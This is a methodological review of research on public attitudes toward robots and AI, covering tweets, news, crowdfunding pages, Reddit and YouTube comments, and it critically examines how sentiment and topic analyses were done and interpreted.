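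The raters could have avoided most of these problems by noting whether the writer of each of the 180 tweets approved of the robot. Instead they recorded only each tweet's category, and the study inferred approval from the clusters. Noting approval directly would have measured opinion, though 180 tweets would still have been too few for a precise estimate.

Javaheri and colleagues also guess at explanations for less prominent findings. They note that interactive and assistive robots together account for almost a quarter of the negative views, and suggest that people may dislike assistive robots because they fear unemployment. Assistive robots account for only seven of those negative labels, which come from three or four tweets. The researchers could have reported what those tweets complained about.

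### From factory machines to companions

Javaheri and colleagues' third question was how talk about robots changed over time. To study it, they used the news items and the Kickstarter pages but not the tweets, which covered too short a period. They took their method from *Modeling Evolution of Topics in Large-Scale Temporal Text Corpora* (Momeni, Karunasekera and colleagues, 2018).

The method divides the texts by period and trains a separate model on each part. The model turns every word into a list of numbers, called a vector, so that words used in similar contexts get similar vectors. The program links words with sufficiently similar vectors in a network, and a clustering algorithm splits the network into groups of closely linked words, which are the topics. Topics in consecutive periods match if they share enough words, and the program uses these matches to record whether a topic has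 grown, shrunk, split, merged or disappeared.

Momeni and colleagues tried this method on American court opinions from 1920 to 2014. Before 1955, the word "race" appeared in topics about horse racing. Around 1960, with the civil rights movement, it began to appear alongside words such as "religion", "ancestry" and "discrimination". The method can evidently detect a real change in how people use a word.

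Those tests used far more text, however. The court collection contained 2.9 million documents, and a second test used 204,521 German news items about property, or about 11,000 a year. Javaheri and colleagues had 18,825 news items and Kickstarter pages, an average of about 2,350 a year. Vectors trained on so little text are less reliable, especially for rarer words. Momeni and colleagues also warn that the clustering step can give different results when run twice on the same network. Javaheri and colleagues repeated their k-means clustering three times but do not report repeating this analysis.

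They merged the yearly topics into eight categories and drew a heat map of each category's importance by year. "Robot Efficiency" and "Autonomous Robots" declined, while "Social Robots" and "Service Robots" rose. From this they infer a shift from "solely industrial-purposed" machines to friendly, multi-purpose gadgets for the home. But they also report that industrial robots remained a key topic throughout, so household and social robots seem to have joined factory robots in the news rather than replaced them.

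The categories may also be misleading because they consist of single words. "Learning" is in the educational robots category, though many articles about robots in the 2010s must have used it in the phrase "machine learning". "Social" could come from "social media". "Service" is in both the autonomous vehicles and drones category, which fell, and the support and service robots category, which rose.

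A change in the mix of sources could also produce the shift. Kickstarter creators sell gadgets to individuals and rarely raise money for industrial robots such as welding arms. If Kickstarter pages made up a larger share of the texts in later years, household robots would become more prominent even if no journalist or creator had changed subject. The preprint does not break down the texts by year and source, so readers can't rule this out. The analysis also leaves out the tweets, so it describes what journalists and creators wrote about, although Javaheri and colleagues present it as a change in how the public thinks of robots.

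They then use the trends to forecast markets. They expect an era of companion robots, with investors "flooding the field with more money", and suggest that the many advocates of sex robots could trigger significant growth in that market. As evidence that topics track markets, they note that the media paid a lot of attention to electric and autonomous cars in the mid-2010s and that electric cars later reached a record market share. But electric cars are not robots, and in the heat map the autonomous category was falling while those sales rose. Attention may rise a few years before sales do, but one example cannot establish that, and journalists also write a lot about products that fail. Cheerful tweets about sex robots also don't show that the people posting them would buy such an expensive product.

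### What changed in the journal version

The journal article has a longer title, *Public vs media opinion on robots and their evolution over recent years* (2020), and a more careful abstract. The preprint's abstract implied that all four collections covered eight years, but the new one states that the tweets cover one year. It also contrasts news coverage with "Twitter users' attitudes" instead of "people's attitude". That is an improvement, although the sentence before it still has "the public" taking a positive position on robots. The abstract still claims that sex robots cause the fiercest debate and that robots have moved from industry into social life.

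The topic analysis seems to have changed more. The reference list now includes the original paper on latent Dirichlet allocation, a standard method that treats each document as a mixture of topics and each topic as a set of words that tend to occur together. It also has several papers on judging whether a topic's words belong together. According to a note, the researchers used the software package Gensim to include bigrams, which are pairs of adjacent words. A program can then treat "machine learning" as a single term, separate from learning at school, which would remove one weakness of the preprint's categories.

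Latent Dirichlet allocation also makes sense for a small collection, because it does not need separate word vectors for each year. Switching to it would be a little awkward for Momeni, whose 2018 paper reported that the network method produced more coherent topics than a time-based variant of latent Dirichlet allocation. The 2018 paper is still in the reference list, so the researchers may have used both methods.

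If the researchers did redo the analysis with a different method, the shift toward social and assistive robots still appeared, which is some evidence that unstable clustering did not cause it. But a new method would not remove the composition effect as long as the texts still mix news stories and sales pitches.

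## Crowdfunding pages: what creators write and what backers pay for

Kickstarter pages were the most positive of the four sources that Javaheri and colleagues compared, but their writers were trying to raise money. Crowdfunding sites also record how many people pledged, how much they pledged, and what they wrote in the comments. Few other sources of found text let a researcher compare a pitch with the reaction to it.

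### How a campaign works

A creator posts a page that describes the project, usually with pictures and a video, and sets a funding goal, a deadline, and rewards for pledges of different sizes. For a robot project, the main reward is normally one of the finished robots. On Kickstarter, according to EBSCO's *Kickstarter*, backers pay nothing if the pledges fall short of the goal. Indiegogo, another large site, offers both this all-or-nothing arrangement and one in which creators keep whatever they collect.

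A pledge is riskier than a purchase because the product may not exist yet. *Backers Beware*, a paper on crowdfunding fraud, cites an estimate that about 9% of funded projects never delivered their rewards.

In 2019 Kickstarter asked creators to stop calling their projects "the world's best" and launched a tool to flag exaggerated names, according to The Verge Today's *Kickstarter asks people to stop claiming their projects are ‘the world’s best’*. Robot makers also write sales pitches outside Kickstarter. *Social robotics for children* lists 653 claims that manufacturers made for 21 robots, mostly about what the robot could do and how a child would benefit. The finished product may not match the pitch. HRI Podcast's *Why Do All Social Robots Fail In The Market* (2021) includes a clip of a reviewer who calls one home robot "almost completely useless", especially compared with its crowdfunding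 video.

Sales text can still be indirect evidence of public attitudes, because creators write what they think will persuade people. If many pages promise that a robot's camera never sends pictures to the internet, creators probably expect buyers to worry about spying, though that expectation may be wrong.

A pledge is firmer evidence than a tweet because it costs money, and it shows that someone wants a particular robot at a particular price. But pledges only capture support, since someone who finds the robot creepy can't pledge against it.

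Whether a campaign succeeds is an even rougher signal, because it depends on the goal. A robot that attracts $90,000 toward a $100,000 goal fails, while one that attracts $6,000 toward a $5,000 goal succeeds. *Fundraiser engagement, third-party endorsement and crowdfunding performance* covers 6,284 Indiegogo projects, of which 5,124 failed. The failed projects attracted an average of $1,687 each, or about $8.6 million in total, more than a third of all the money pledged.

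Most comments come from people who have already pledged, and much of what they write concerns delivery dates and faulty parts. The tone of their comments therefore depends a good deal on how the creator is treating them.

### Which home robots attract backers

Researchers have coded the home robots on Kickstarter and Indiegogo by use, form, price, intended users and whether the robot was social, then compared how many backers each type attracted. Robots for health and fitness, for security and monitoring, and for general education had significantly more backers than others. So did robots that looked like cartoon characters or animals, and robots for a single group of users. Social robots had between 1.2 and 3.2 times as many backers on average as non-social ones.

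Each doubling of a robot's price went with only a 20% fall in the number of backers. At that rate, an $800 robot would have about half as many backers as a $100 robot, but if each backer bought one, it would raise about four times as much money. Researchers can therefore reach different conclusions about what people want depending on whether they rank robots by backers or by dollars.

The popularity of social robots on crowdfunding sites is compatible with the 2012 European survey in which most people wanted to ban robots from care work. A campaign needs only a few hundred or a few thousand enthusiasts, and its figures don't include people who want a ban. Someone could also want a robot pet and still oppose robot nurses.

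Comparing backer numbers also cannot show whether a feature itself attracts backers. Cartoon-like robots may do well because people find them charming, or because the companies that make them are better at marketing. The same research found that home and social robots fail no more often than other innovative products, despite several well-known collapses. Failure rates don't directly measure attitudes, though, because a product can fail over its price, its battery or its maker's finances while people still like robots.

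### Upbeat pages and funding

Several studies have scored the wording of crowdfunding pages and related the scores to funding. The largest, *Behavioral Insights from Crowdfunding Financing* by Janků, Kučerová and Dařena (2023), covers 267,830 Kickstarter projects of all kinds from 2009 to 2017. They used VADER to score the wording and also looked for emotional cues, meaning words or phrases that prompt a particular feeling. They controlled for the funding goal, the campaign length, the text length, and the numbers of reward levels and pictures.

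Tone was still related to success after these adjustments. Words of fear, anxiety or despair lowered the chance of funding, and had a stronger effect than words of enthusiasm, gratitude or humility. Favourable comments from other backers raised the chance of success, and negative ones could put people off a project that had nearly reached its goal.

Yosipof, Drori and colleagues (2024), in *Textual sentiment analysis and description characteristics in crowdfunding success*, studied products closer to robotics. They scored the descriptions of 657 Kickstarter and Indiegogo campaigns for cybersecurity products and the "internet of things" (everyday objects with sensors and a network connection). Here too, the description's VADER score was associated with success. They suspected that backers who can't judge the technology rely more on the tone of the pitch.

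The evidence from other kinds of crowdfunding is mixed. Yosipof and colleagues cite one finding that strongly positive wording is associated with success on reward sites, and another that negative emotion is associated with success where backers receive shares in a company. In a third study they cite, of more than 30,000 business loan requests, lenders funded negative pitches faster.

Even a consistent link between upbeat wording and funding would not show that the public likes robots. If most people disliked robots, cheerful robot pages could still raise more than gloomy ones. These studies compare pages with one another, so they cannot detect dislike that lowers funding for robots as a whole. Janků and colleagues also studied projects for many kinds of product, so their result concerns persuasion on Kickstarter in general.

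Backers may also be responding to a working prototype rather than to the tone of the page. Yosipof and colleagues note that confident authors tend to write more positively, and creators with a working prototype have good reason to be confident. In addition, VADER tends to give long texts extreme scores, so whole sales pages bunch near the top of the scale and small differences between them mean little.

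### Kickstarter's AI rule

According to Kickstarter's *Introducing Our AI Policy*, creators who submitted projects from 29 August 2023 had to say whether and how they used AI. Each creator's answer appears on the project page in a section called "Use of AI". Researchers could then compare pledges to projects that disclosed using AI with pledges to the rest.

*From human hands to machine minds*, a conference paper, does this for 10,682 American projects from the rule's first year, 701 of which had a "Use of AI" section. Allowing for the goal, category, creator's experience and other factors, the AI projects raised 67% less money and had 49% fewer backers. The paper also measures the gap by kind of AI project and level of funding. The percentages below are converted from its logarithmic estimates.

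| AI projects compared with other projects | Shortfall in money pledged |
|---|---|
| All AI projects | 67% |
| Projects developing AI technology (81) | 89% |
| Projects with AI-generated content (335) | 60% |
| Projects using AI in another way (334) | 62% |
| At the 25th percentile of funding | 85% |
| At the median | 55% |
| At the 75th percentile | 14% |

The last three rows show that the gap is mostly among campaigns that raised little. An AI project near the top of the range raised nearly as much as a comparable project without AI. The average therefore partly reflects a large number of AI campaigns that hardly anyone backed, some of which may have been poor projects for other reasons. When the researchers reweighted the non-AI projects to resemble the AI ones in goal, length, creator's record and other characteristics, the gap fell to 53%, but reweighting can't adjust for the quality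 of the idea.

The researchers attribute part of the gap, only about 1% by their estimates (0.013 of 1.111 on the logarithmic scale), to "abnormal tone", meaning wording more positive than a project's goal, duration and other features would predict. AI pages had slightly more of it, and pages with more of it tended to receive less funding.

They also found that AI projects did better in states that voted Democratic in 2020 and in states where more high schools teach computer science, and they take this as a sign of local openness to AI. But those are the creators' states, and backers can live anywhere. The researchers cite a study of another online funding market in which only 7% of investments stayed within one state.

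Wang and Liang (2026), in *How to Disclose?*, tried to isolate the rule's effect by comparing projects before and after it. They used 132 keywords, such as "machine learning" and "ChatGPT", to identify AI-related projects among 35,832 that ended between August 2022 and August 2024. AI-related projects raised about 25% more than otherwise similar ones in the year before the rule and about 25% less in the year after. Relative to other projects, the money they raised fell by 39.8% and their number of backers fell by 23.9%.

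Wang and Liang attribute this to disclosure, but their figures leave room for doubt. Only 1,185 of the about 5,300 projects that matched the keywords disclosed AI use. If the matching projects were spread evenly over the two years, roughly 3,000 came after the rule, and most of those had no disclosure for backers to react to.

Public attitudes toward AI may also have worsened in the same months, or cheap tools may have drawn in creators who put less work into their campaigns (a composition effect). Wang and Liang checked that the two groups followed similar trends before August 2023, but that check can't detect a change that arrived with the rule or after it. Still, later analyses of more than 63,000 campaigns launched between 2022 and 2024 also found that disclosure was associated with a lower chance of success, mainly because fewer people pledged.

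### Enthusiasm about AI

Wang and Liang also scored the wording of the disclosures with VADER. Projects with unusually positive disclosures raised about 46% less than other projects that disclosed AI. Janků and colleagues also used VADER on projects from the same site and found that negative wording was the greater risk, but they scored the whole pitch rather than only the passage about AI. In Wang and Liang's data, positive wording about AI would be a misleading measure of public approval because it was associated with lower funding.

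To find out why, Wang and Liang ran four online experiments with 318 Americans. Each participant read about a project with one of two versions of its disclosure and rated their willingness to pledge on a seven-point scale. The gushing version scored 3.2 and the moderate one 4.6. Readers of the gushing version were also much more likely to suspect "AI washing", or exaggerated claims about AI (5.5 against 2.3).

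The effect was larger when the disclosure described AI as doing most of the work. Willingness to pledge was 1.9, compared with 4.6 when AI played a small part, and ratings of the creator's competence fell from 5.8 to 2.6. The groups were small, with about 40 people each before Wang and Liang excluded the 52 who had misjudged the version they read. Nobody had to spend any money. But the results suggest that AI projects get low pledges partly because of how people judge the creator, so someone who refuses to pay for a game with AI illustrations may still be happy to use a chatbot at work.

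There is little research on what backers write about AI-made content. *From human hands to machine minds* used a language model to score 101,973 comments on 5,665 projects, and found that AI projects with positive comments had a smaller shortfall. However, the scores covered all comments, including those about other matters such as late deliveries. The link could also run the other way, because backers may comment more positively when a campaign is doing well.

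Some of the anger also appears on other sites. Sensi-SL's *As public perception of AI sours, crowdfunding platforms scramble* reports that fans of the company behind the card game *Star Realms* complained on social media about its AI-assisted art, and some said they would not buy from it again. Other games made with AI raised millions of dollars from thousands of backers. Researchers would therefore reach opposite conclusions about whether players accept AI art if they looked only at the posts or only at the pledges.

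### Who launches, who backs and which pages remain

The mix of creators on these sites changes over time. In Robohub's *Why do robotics crowdfunding projects fail*, one participant said that failures had made people sceptical of new companies too. Another said they rarely heard startups discuss crowdfunding as a first choice any more. If the stronger robot companies raise their money elsewhere, those left on Kickstarter will attract fewer pledges even if the public likes robots as much as before.

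Weigel, a researcher at Indiana University, cites a Pew Research Center finding that almost one in four Americans have contributed to a crowdfunding project of some kind. Far fewer will have backed a robot. *The reward-based crowdfunding*, a doctoral thesis, examines 3,286 people on Kickstarter and Indiegogo who had each contributed between 10 and 897 times. Adding up the backers of many projects counts such people repeatedly.

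The conference paper on AI projects started with 18,535 downloaded records and excluded duplicates, live campaigns and cancelled campaigns, which left 10,682. The cancelled campaigns are probably not a random sample, since creators have the most reason to cancel when pledges are low.

The sites also decide which projects may appear. BackerKit's *AI Policy* bars content made solely with generative AI. The board game site Gamefound announced rules on AI disclosure in February 2026, according to Martin (2026), in *Gamefound to Require Disclosure of Generative AI Use in Crowdfunding Projects*. Kickstarter goes beyond disclosure in *Can I use AI-generated content in my project?*, which lets it suspend projects that rely too heavily on generative AI and requires technology projects to show a real prototype on video. It also bans AI companions that offer romance or sex and those marketed mainly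 to children or their parents. If such companions are missing from a later collection of Kickstarter pages, the ban is the most likely reason.

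## How people talk about robots on Reddit, Twitter and YouTube

On Reddit, Twitter and YouTube, even people who will never own a robot write about robots, usually in response to a video, a news story or another user's remark. Most people who comment on a crowdfunding page, by contrast, have already paid for the product.

### Six words on Reddit

Savela and colleagues have by far the largest collection, with comments from 137,344 Reddit forums. The comments date from January 2006 to October 2018, ending four years before the release of ChatGPT. VADER labelled between half and almost three-quarters of them positive, depending on the search term.

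| Search term | Comments | Median length (words) | Positive |
|---|---|---|---|
| robot | 3,433,554 | 38 | 50.9% |
| AI | 2,821,614 | 61 | 57.1% |
| automation | 879,092 | 78 | 63.0% |
| bot | 21,559,939 | 88 | 63.7% |
| software agent | 18,324 | 208 | 68.3% |
| intelligent agent | 15,119 | 242 | 73.6% |

Savela and colleagues expected word choice to matter because each word has its own history. "Robot" comes from a 1920 Czech play about mechanical slaves, and films have since added to its associations. The researchers suggest that "robot" and "AI" have the lowest positive shares because people find these technologies the most threatening.

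Comment length may explain the differences in the table, where the positive share rises in the same order as the median comment length. Longer comments are less likely to be scored neutral, and most non-neutral comments are positive in all six collections. Without the neutral comments, the gap between "robot" and "AI" almost disappears, at 62% and 63% positive, while "bot" stands out at 77%.

A higher score for bots than for robots doesn't show that people like bots better. On Reddit, a bot may be a chat program, a computer-controlled player in a game or an automated account that corrects spelling. Comments from automated accounts often include "please" and "thank you", which may raise the score. The sets of comments for each term also hardly overlap, since at most about 3% of the comments contained more than one of the six terms. Savela and colleagues are therefore comparing separate conversations,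 about different things and partly among different people. A researcher could test whether the word itself changes attitudes by describing the same machine to two random halves of a survey sample, calling it a robot in one half and an AI in the other.

### Home, power, money and the future

Savela and colleagues also examined which subjects were associated with positive comments. They used Linguistic Inquiry and Word Count (LIWC), a program that reports what percentage of a text's words belong to categories such as home or money. They fitted regression models to estimate how the probability of a positive label changes with each percentage, holding the comment's length and date constant. The figures below are the change in that probability, in percentage points, when a category's share of the words rises by ten percentage points.

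| Vocabulary | robot | AI | automation | bot | software agent | intelligent agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leisure | +11.6 | +21.9 | +24.3 | -4.2 | +19.5 | +22.1 |
| Money | +11.7 | +17.8 | +1.1 | -11.2 | +17.7 | +16.0 |
| Future | +3.0 | +6.6 | -6.5 | +7.9 | +20.0 | +16.8 |
| Home | -3.8 | -9.2 | +4.7 | -16.4 | +7.6 (not significant) | -51.0 |
| Power | -3.5 | -7.6 | -6.3 | +24.2 | -15.2 | -22.3 |
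| Past | -0.3 | -3.2 | -2.6 | +11.3 | -15.8 | -14.6 |

One study concludes that leisure, money and the future go with positive talk about robotic technologies, while home, power and the past go with negative or neutral talk. This pattern holds for "robot", "AI" and "intelligent agent". For "automation", the results for home and the future are reversed, perhaps because people who write about the future of automation are often worried about jobs. For "bot", which accounts for 75% of all the comments, four of the six results are reversed.

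Most of the effects are also tiny in practice, because few comments contain close to ten extra words per hundred from one category. In the average "robot" comment, about 0.2% of the words concern the home. A comment one standard deviation above that has about 1.2 percentage points more home words, and its chance of being positive is less than half a percentage point lower. Savela and colleagues nevertheless advise developers and policymakers to help people feel secure about technology that enters their homes. That may be good advice, but such a small effect gives it little support. The effect of leisure words in "AI" comments is larger, at about five points per standard deviation.

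There is also no comparison with Reddit comments about other subjects. People presumably sound more cheerful about leisure than about power whether or not a robot is involved. Some words may also count twice, such as "play", which is probably in both LIWC's leisure category and VADER's list of positive words. Without a comparison, we can't tell how much of the pattern is about robots.

The finding about money surprised Savela and colleagues, who had reason to expect fear of unemployment. They suggest that people were writing about efficiency and economic benefits. But people also use money words when they are pleased with the price of a robot vacuum cleaner, and nobody read the comments to see which explanation fits.

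### What people tweeted when vandals destroyed hitchBOT

Savela and colleagues looked at yearly totals and left the effect of particular events to later research. Fraser, Zeller and colleagues studied one such event, the destruction of HitchBOT, in *How do we feel when a robot dies?* HitchBOT was a talking robot about the size of a five-year-old, with a plastic bin for a body and pool noodles for limbs. It could not move, so it relied on strangers for lifts. In 2014 it crossed Canada in 26 days, and in 2015 a twin toured Germany and the Netherlands. The twin then set out across the United States from Massachusetts on 17 July, and vandals destroyed it in Philadelphia two weeks later. Two of the researchers had created the HitchBOT project.

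They collected 188,082 tweets that mentioned the robot's account from May 2014 to November 2015. After they removed plain retweets, duplicates, the robot's own tweets and tweets in languages other than English, French, German and Dutch, 63,632 remained. They scored the words with one lexicon that links 14,182 words to eight emotions and another that rates how pleasant words are from 0 to 1. They ignored the word "robot" because it appeared in 30% of the tweets and could have added its own score to each.

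After the robot was destroyed, words associated with anger made up 4.7 times as large a share of the text as before, words associated with disgust 3.8 times, and words associated with sadness 3.6 times. The average pleasantness of the words fell from 0.67 to 0.55. Fraser and colleagues see this as a sign that people had formed an emotional connection with the robot, and they think the reaction was too intense to be about property damage alone.

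Part of the increase, though, comes from people reporting what happened. The 30 most frequent very unpleasant words occurred 10,148 times after the destruction, and "destroyed", "demise", "death" and "destruction" account for 56% of those occurrences. Someone only passing on the news would have used one of these four words. "Murder" (413 times), "shame" (214) and "wrong" (178) are better evidence of moral outrage but are much rarer.

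The people tweeting had probably changed as well. There are 18,345 tweets from the 14 months before hitchBOT was destroyed and 45,287 from the three and a half months after. Many of the later writers must have heard of hitchBOT only because it made the news, so the figures don't show how the feelings of its earlier followers changed.

The scores also don't measure whom the anger was aimed at. Most of the tweets that Fraser and colleagues quote take the robot's side, and one calls it "poor little hitchy". A minority celebrated its destruction, including one that described hitchBOT as smug and said it deserved to die. That writer gave the robot a personality and still approved of killing it. Both kinds of tweet add to the count of negative words. Even the share of words linked to trust rose slightly after the destruction, partly because people were being ironic about Philadelphia, the "city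 of brotherly love".

Fraser and colleagues also compared the trips through Canada, Germany and the United States, leaving out the Netherlands because it had only 211 tweets. An earlier questionnaire had found Americans more positive about robots than Germans or the Dutch, so they expected the American tweets to be the friendliest. The three trips turned out to be very similar, and the differences that they did find mostly had little to do with national attitudes:

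- The American tweets had the most sad words even before the destruction, because the robot spent its first week unable to get a lift out of its starting point.
- The German tweets had the most words of disgust. The commonest was "schade", which usually means "what a pity", but the translated lexicon rendered it as "bummer", a word linked to disgust.

Few tweets included a location, so the researchers assigned each tweet to the country hitchBOT was visiting at the time. This seems reasonable for Germany, where 75% of the tweets were in German, but an English tweet during the American trip could have come from anywhere.

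### Comments under videos of humanlike robots

YouTube lets researchers compare reactions to different robots because each video has its own comments. Much of this research tests the uncanny valley, the roboticist Masahiro Mori's 1970 hypothesis that people find a robot more appealing as it becomes more humanlike, until it is almost human and they find it disturbing.

Strait, Aguillon and colleagues (2017), in *The Public's Perception of Humanlike Robots*, chose popular videos of 12 mechanical-looking robots, such as Honda's Asimo, and 12 highly humanlike ones, such as Hiroshi Ishiguro's Geminoids. They took 50 comments from each video, 1,200 in total, and discarded any irrelevant or incomprehensible ones. Three assistants who did not know the hypotheses then coded the rest by hand. Their agreement, corrected for chance, ranged from 0.71 to 0.88, far better than that between VADER and human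 readers on Reddit comments.

| Per video, on average | Mechanical-looking robots | Highly humanlike robots |
|---|---|---|
| Tone, from -1 (negative) to 1 (positive) | 0.36 | -0.15 |
| Comments that call the robot creepy, unsettling or similar | 5% | 22% |
| Sexualised comments | 6% | 24% |

The printed test statistics are much too large for 24 videos, but recalculating them from the averages and spreads still gives clear differences in all three rows. The cause of these differences is less clear, because the highly humanlike robots differ from the others in what they do as well as in how they look. An android in a video often just talks or changes its expression, and viewers may be reacting to its stiff movement or to the fact that it does nothing impressive.

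Strait and colleagues also tested whether people dislike humanlike robots because they fear losing their jobs to them or being overthrown by them. Neither subject came up more often in comments on videos of humanlike robots. Videos with more mentions of a takeover had more negative comments (a correlation of -0.46), but the correlation with remarks about creepiness was stronger (-0.65). The stronger correlation is partly a result of the coding, because a coder who marks a comment as calling the robot creepy will usually also mark it as negative.

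The share of sexualised comments depended on the robot's apparent gender. Among highly humanlike robots, they made up 44% of the comments on female ones and 4% of those on male ones. Among mechanical-looking robots, the figures were 9% for those designed as female and 4% for the rest, a gap that could be due to chance. Strait and colleagues added the category only after noticing how common such comments were. They suspect that the commenters were mostly white men, but YouTube provides no information to confirm this. The comments are better evidence of how these people treat female figures online than of what they think of robotics.

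*Uncanny, sexy, and threatening robots* (2021) repeated the comparison with 1,788 comments on 27 videos and got mostly the same results. Moderately humanlike robots attracted fewer negative comments than highly humanlike ones, and commenters again sexualised female robots more often than male ones. *‘It is really interesting how that small robot impacts humans.’* (Łupkowski, Danilewicz and colleagues, 2022) describes another follow-up, which found more dehumanising comments about robots that looked Asian or Black than about one that looked white.

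The uncanny valley result also appears with a different method. Ratajczyk used software to analyse more than 220,000 comments on 1,515 videos of robots of all kinds, and found that people used words that conveyed eeriness for the very humanlike ones. Smaller robots attracted more positive wording. In *Humanlike Robots as Employees in the Hotel Industry*, Yu found negative views of humanlike robots and more openness to those with cartoon-like features, though the comments came from only two videos. In the crowdfunding results, robots that looked like cartoon characters or animals also had more backers.

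### An optimistic reading of the same videos

In *Public Perception of Android Robots*, Vlachos and Tan (2018) reached a more positive conclusion from some of the same material. They collected all 10,301 comments under four videos of the androids Geminoid-F, Geminoid-DK, Sophia and Jules. The videos had 22,503 likes and 3,306 dislikes. Vlachos and Tan took this to mean that the commenters were optimistic about androids, or at least enjoyed learning about them.

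But likes can be a misleading measure of attitudes toward robots. A like is a reaction to the video, which a viewer can enjoy because the robot in it is so creepy, and most people who click like never comment. Strait and colleagues' study included 12 videos of highly humanlike robots, among them both of the Geminoid videos. About 94% of the ratings on these 12 videos were likes, yet the coded comments were negative on average.

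Vlachos and Tan also used latent Dirichlet allocation to look for topics and report three equally important ones. The first concerns relationships between people and robots ("women", "sex", "love"), and the second concerns technical matters ("program", "express", "question"). The third, which they call the "science fiction valley", mixes creepiness with films and games ("skynet", "uncanni", "job").

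These topics are unreliable because the program had very little to learn from. Vlachos and Tan saved the comments as four text files, one per video, and their word counts imply that the program treated each file as a single document. It could therefore learn only which words were more common under one video than another, and not, for example, that people who mention Skynet also mention killing, which it could have learned from thousands of separate comments. Vlachos and Tan also dropped every word that did not appear in all four files, which left 694 of 16,857. Sophia's video supplied 63% of the comments, so this would have removed much of what people said only about Sophia.

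The simple word counts are more informative. "Creepy" appeared 336 times, "kill" 263 times and "job" 178 times. "Synth", a name for artificial humans in the video game *Fallout*, appeared 247 times, which shows that people readily refer to fiction when they discuss real robots.

It is hard to tell how seriously commenters mean their references to a robot takeover. Strait and colleagues' coders counted any explicit mention of an apocalyptic theme, including the *Terminator* films, as such a reference, so jokes and genuine fears count equally. These references may also be less common than they seem. Wasielewska found 632 references to science fiction in 29,365 comments about 16 real social robots, or roughly one for every 46 comments.

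### Robots that people kick, mock and rob

The hitchBOT tweets came from a single incident, while Tolj, Neef and Bruno (2026), in *Sympathy as a Lens for Human–Robot Interaction*, examined comments on a set of YouTube videos of people mistreating robots. They compared comments on humanoid robots (58,826), wheeled delivery robots (27,193) and animal-like robots (17,394). In the videos, for example, engineers shove a robot to test its balance, an internet celebrity's friends kick one, and a man follows delivery robots around insulting them.

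Two people labelled 900 popular comments as positive, neutral or negative, and agreed on 76% of them. Agreement was highest for humanoids (82%) and lowest for delivery robots (68%). Tolj and colleagues then compared six programs on the comments that both people had labelled the same way. The best language model had an F1 score of 0.80, compared with 0.59 for VADER.

Most comments about each of the three kinds of robot were labeled negative, but the researchers had told the language models to use that label for pity, such as "poor robot", and for anger at the mistreatment. Comments that enjoyed the abuse were labeled positive. The negative label also covered jokes and worries that the robots would remember the abuse and take revenge. The totals therefore combine sympathy for robots with fear of them, without separate counts for each.

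Tolj and colleagues write that most of the comments express concern for the robots' well-being. Their phrase counts show that sympathy was common, but not that most comments expressed it. Among the comments on which VADER and two models trained on tweets agreed, "poor robot" appeared 379 times for humanoids, 93 times for animal-like robots and 88 times for delivery robots. The filtering also makes it harder to judge whether sympathetic comments were a majority. All six programs agreed on only 26.5% of the comments, and those that remained were the most clear-cut, with most sarcasm and film references filtered out.

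The kind of robot in a video had almost no association with the sentiment of the comments, scoring between 0.03 and 0.09 on a scale where 0 means no association and 1 a perfect one. This doesn't necessarily contradict research on the uncanny valley, because none of the robots looked like a real person, and the abuse shown in every video probably mattered more than the robot's shape. Most of the comments also came from two Boston Dynamics videos, one of which supplied 80% of the humanoid comments and the other 92% of the animal-like ones.

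Tolj and colleagues describe a study of 117 TikTok videos of people encountering delivery robots, in which most of the 2,067 comments were positive. Viewers called the robots cute and felt sorry for those that got stuck. Sympathy for a robot can therefore appear in friendly comments as well as in the negative comments on abuse videos.

### The same robot on two platforms

Łupkowski and colleagues compared how people on different websites talked about the same robot. They chose Vector, a toy-like, hand-sized household robot, after its maker announced that it would shut down the servers Vector needed to understand speech. Owners were distraught, and one wrote, "I never thought I could love a robot."

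The researchers hand-coded 2,635 comments from Reddit and YouTube and found that almost 20% expressed an "attitude" toward the robot Vector. By this they mainly mean that the commenter treated Vector as a being with feelings or a will of its own, or declared affection for it, so the term is narrower than a favourable or unfavourable opinion. The mix of these attitudes differed between the two sites. The Reddit comments came from a forum dedicated to Vector and its maker, where owners are probably more common than under a YouTube video.

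Wasielewska identified 5,762 attitudes in the larger collection, also about one for every five comments. The two figures aren't independent, since Wasielewska also worked on the Vector study. They suggest that most comments under a robot video reveal little about how the writer sees the robot, and a program that must score every comment will score those too.

Social media posts are also hard to compare across countries. *Discovering public attitudes and emotions toward educational robots through online reviews* (Wang, Wan and colleagues, 2024) compared posts about educational robots on Twitter and on Weibo, a similar Chinese platform. On Weibo, positive posts were about the robots' features, functions and global spread, and negative posts were about professional quality, a social crisis and the emotional experience. On Twitter, people praised the robots' part in the curriculum, social interaction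 and support for teaching. They criticised the robots' teaching ability, their lack of human care and the emotional experience.

The two groups probably encountered different products, and they wrote in different languages under different rules about what they may post, so the lists don't establish that Chinese users care about technology and Western users about teaching. The analysis tool can also create differences between languages, as the hitchBOT study found with "schade". The one complaint on both lists, about the emotional experience, is more convincing, because differences in products, language and posting rules would tend to hide a shared concern.

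### Why one overall score is misleading

Savela and colleagues' six Reddit collections on robotic technologies are 61.5% positive when pooled. Leaving out the search term "bot" lowers the figure to 54.9%. This drop comes from the choice of search terms, not a change in attitudes, and is larger than the six-point gap between "robot" and "AI". Similarly, results from YouTube comments would depend on how many of the videos showed androids, and results from tweets about hitchBOT would depend on whether collection stopped before or after 1 August 2015.

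A more useful report would separate results by kind of robot and by event, and say what the negative comments were directed at. The hitchBOT tweets and the comments on abuse videos would mostly count as support for robots, while complaints about creepy androids would count as criticism of a particular design. The same person could feel sorry for a battered delivery robot and find Sophia repulsive.

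## Tweets about AI before and after ChatGPT

The launch of ChatGPT on 30 November 2022 set off a burst of tweets, as the destruction of hitchBOT had, but on a far larger scale. Miyazaki, Murayama and colleagues (2023), in *Public Perception of Generative AI on Twitter*, found that the number of people using AI hashtags had been steady since 2020 until it rose steeply within weeks of the launch. Researchers who compare tweets from before and after the launch are therefore partly comparing different people.

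### Enthusiasts and experts in 2017

Manikonda and Kambhampati (2017), in *Tweeting AI*, made an early attempt to find out who tweets about AI and in what tone. They collected about 200,000 tweets that 33,000 people posted in February 2017 with hashtags such as #ai and #machinelearning. They compared these "general" tweeters with 9,851 experts. To find the experts, they started with 100 known ones and searched the accounts those people followed, keeping profiles that used the vocabulary of AI research and excluding those with words such as "reporter" or "marketing".

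The most common job words in the general tweeters' profiles included "manager", "entrepreneur", "consultant" and "founder", so this group did not represent the general public. The study mostly compares people who do business around AI with people who research or build it.

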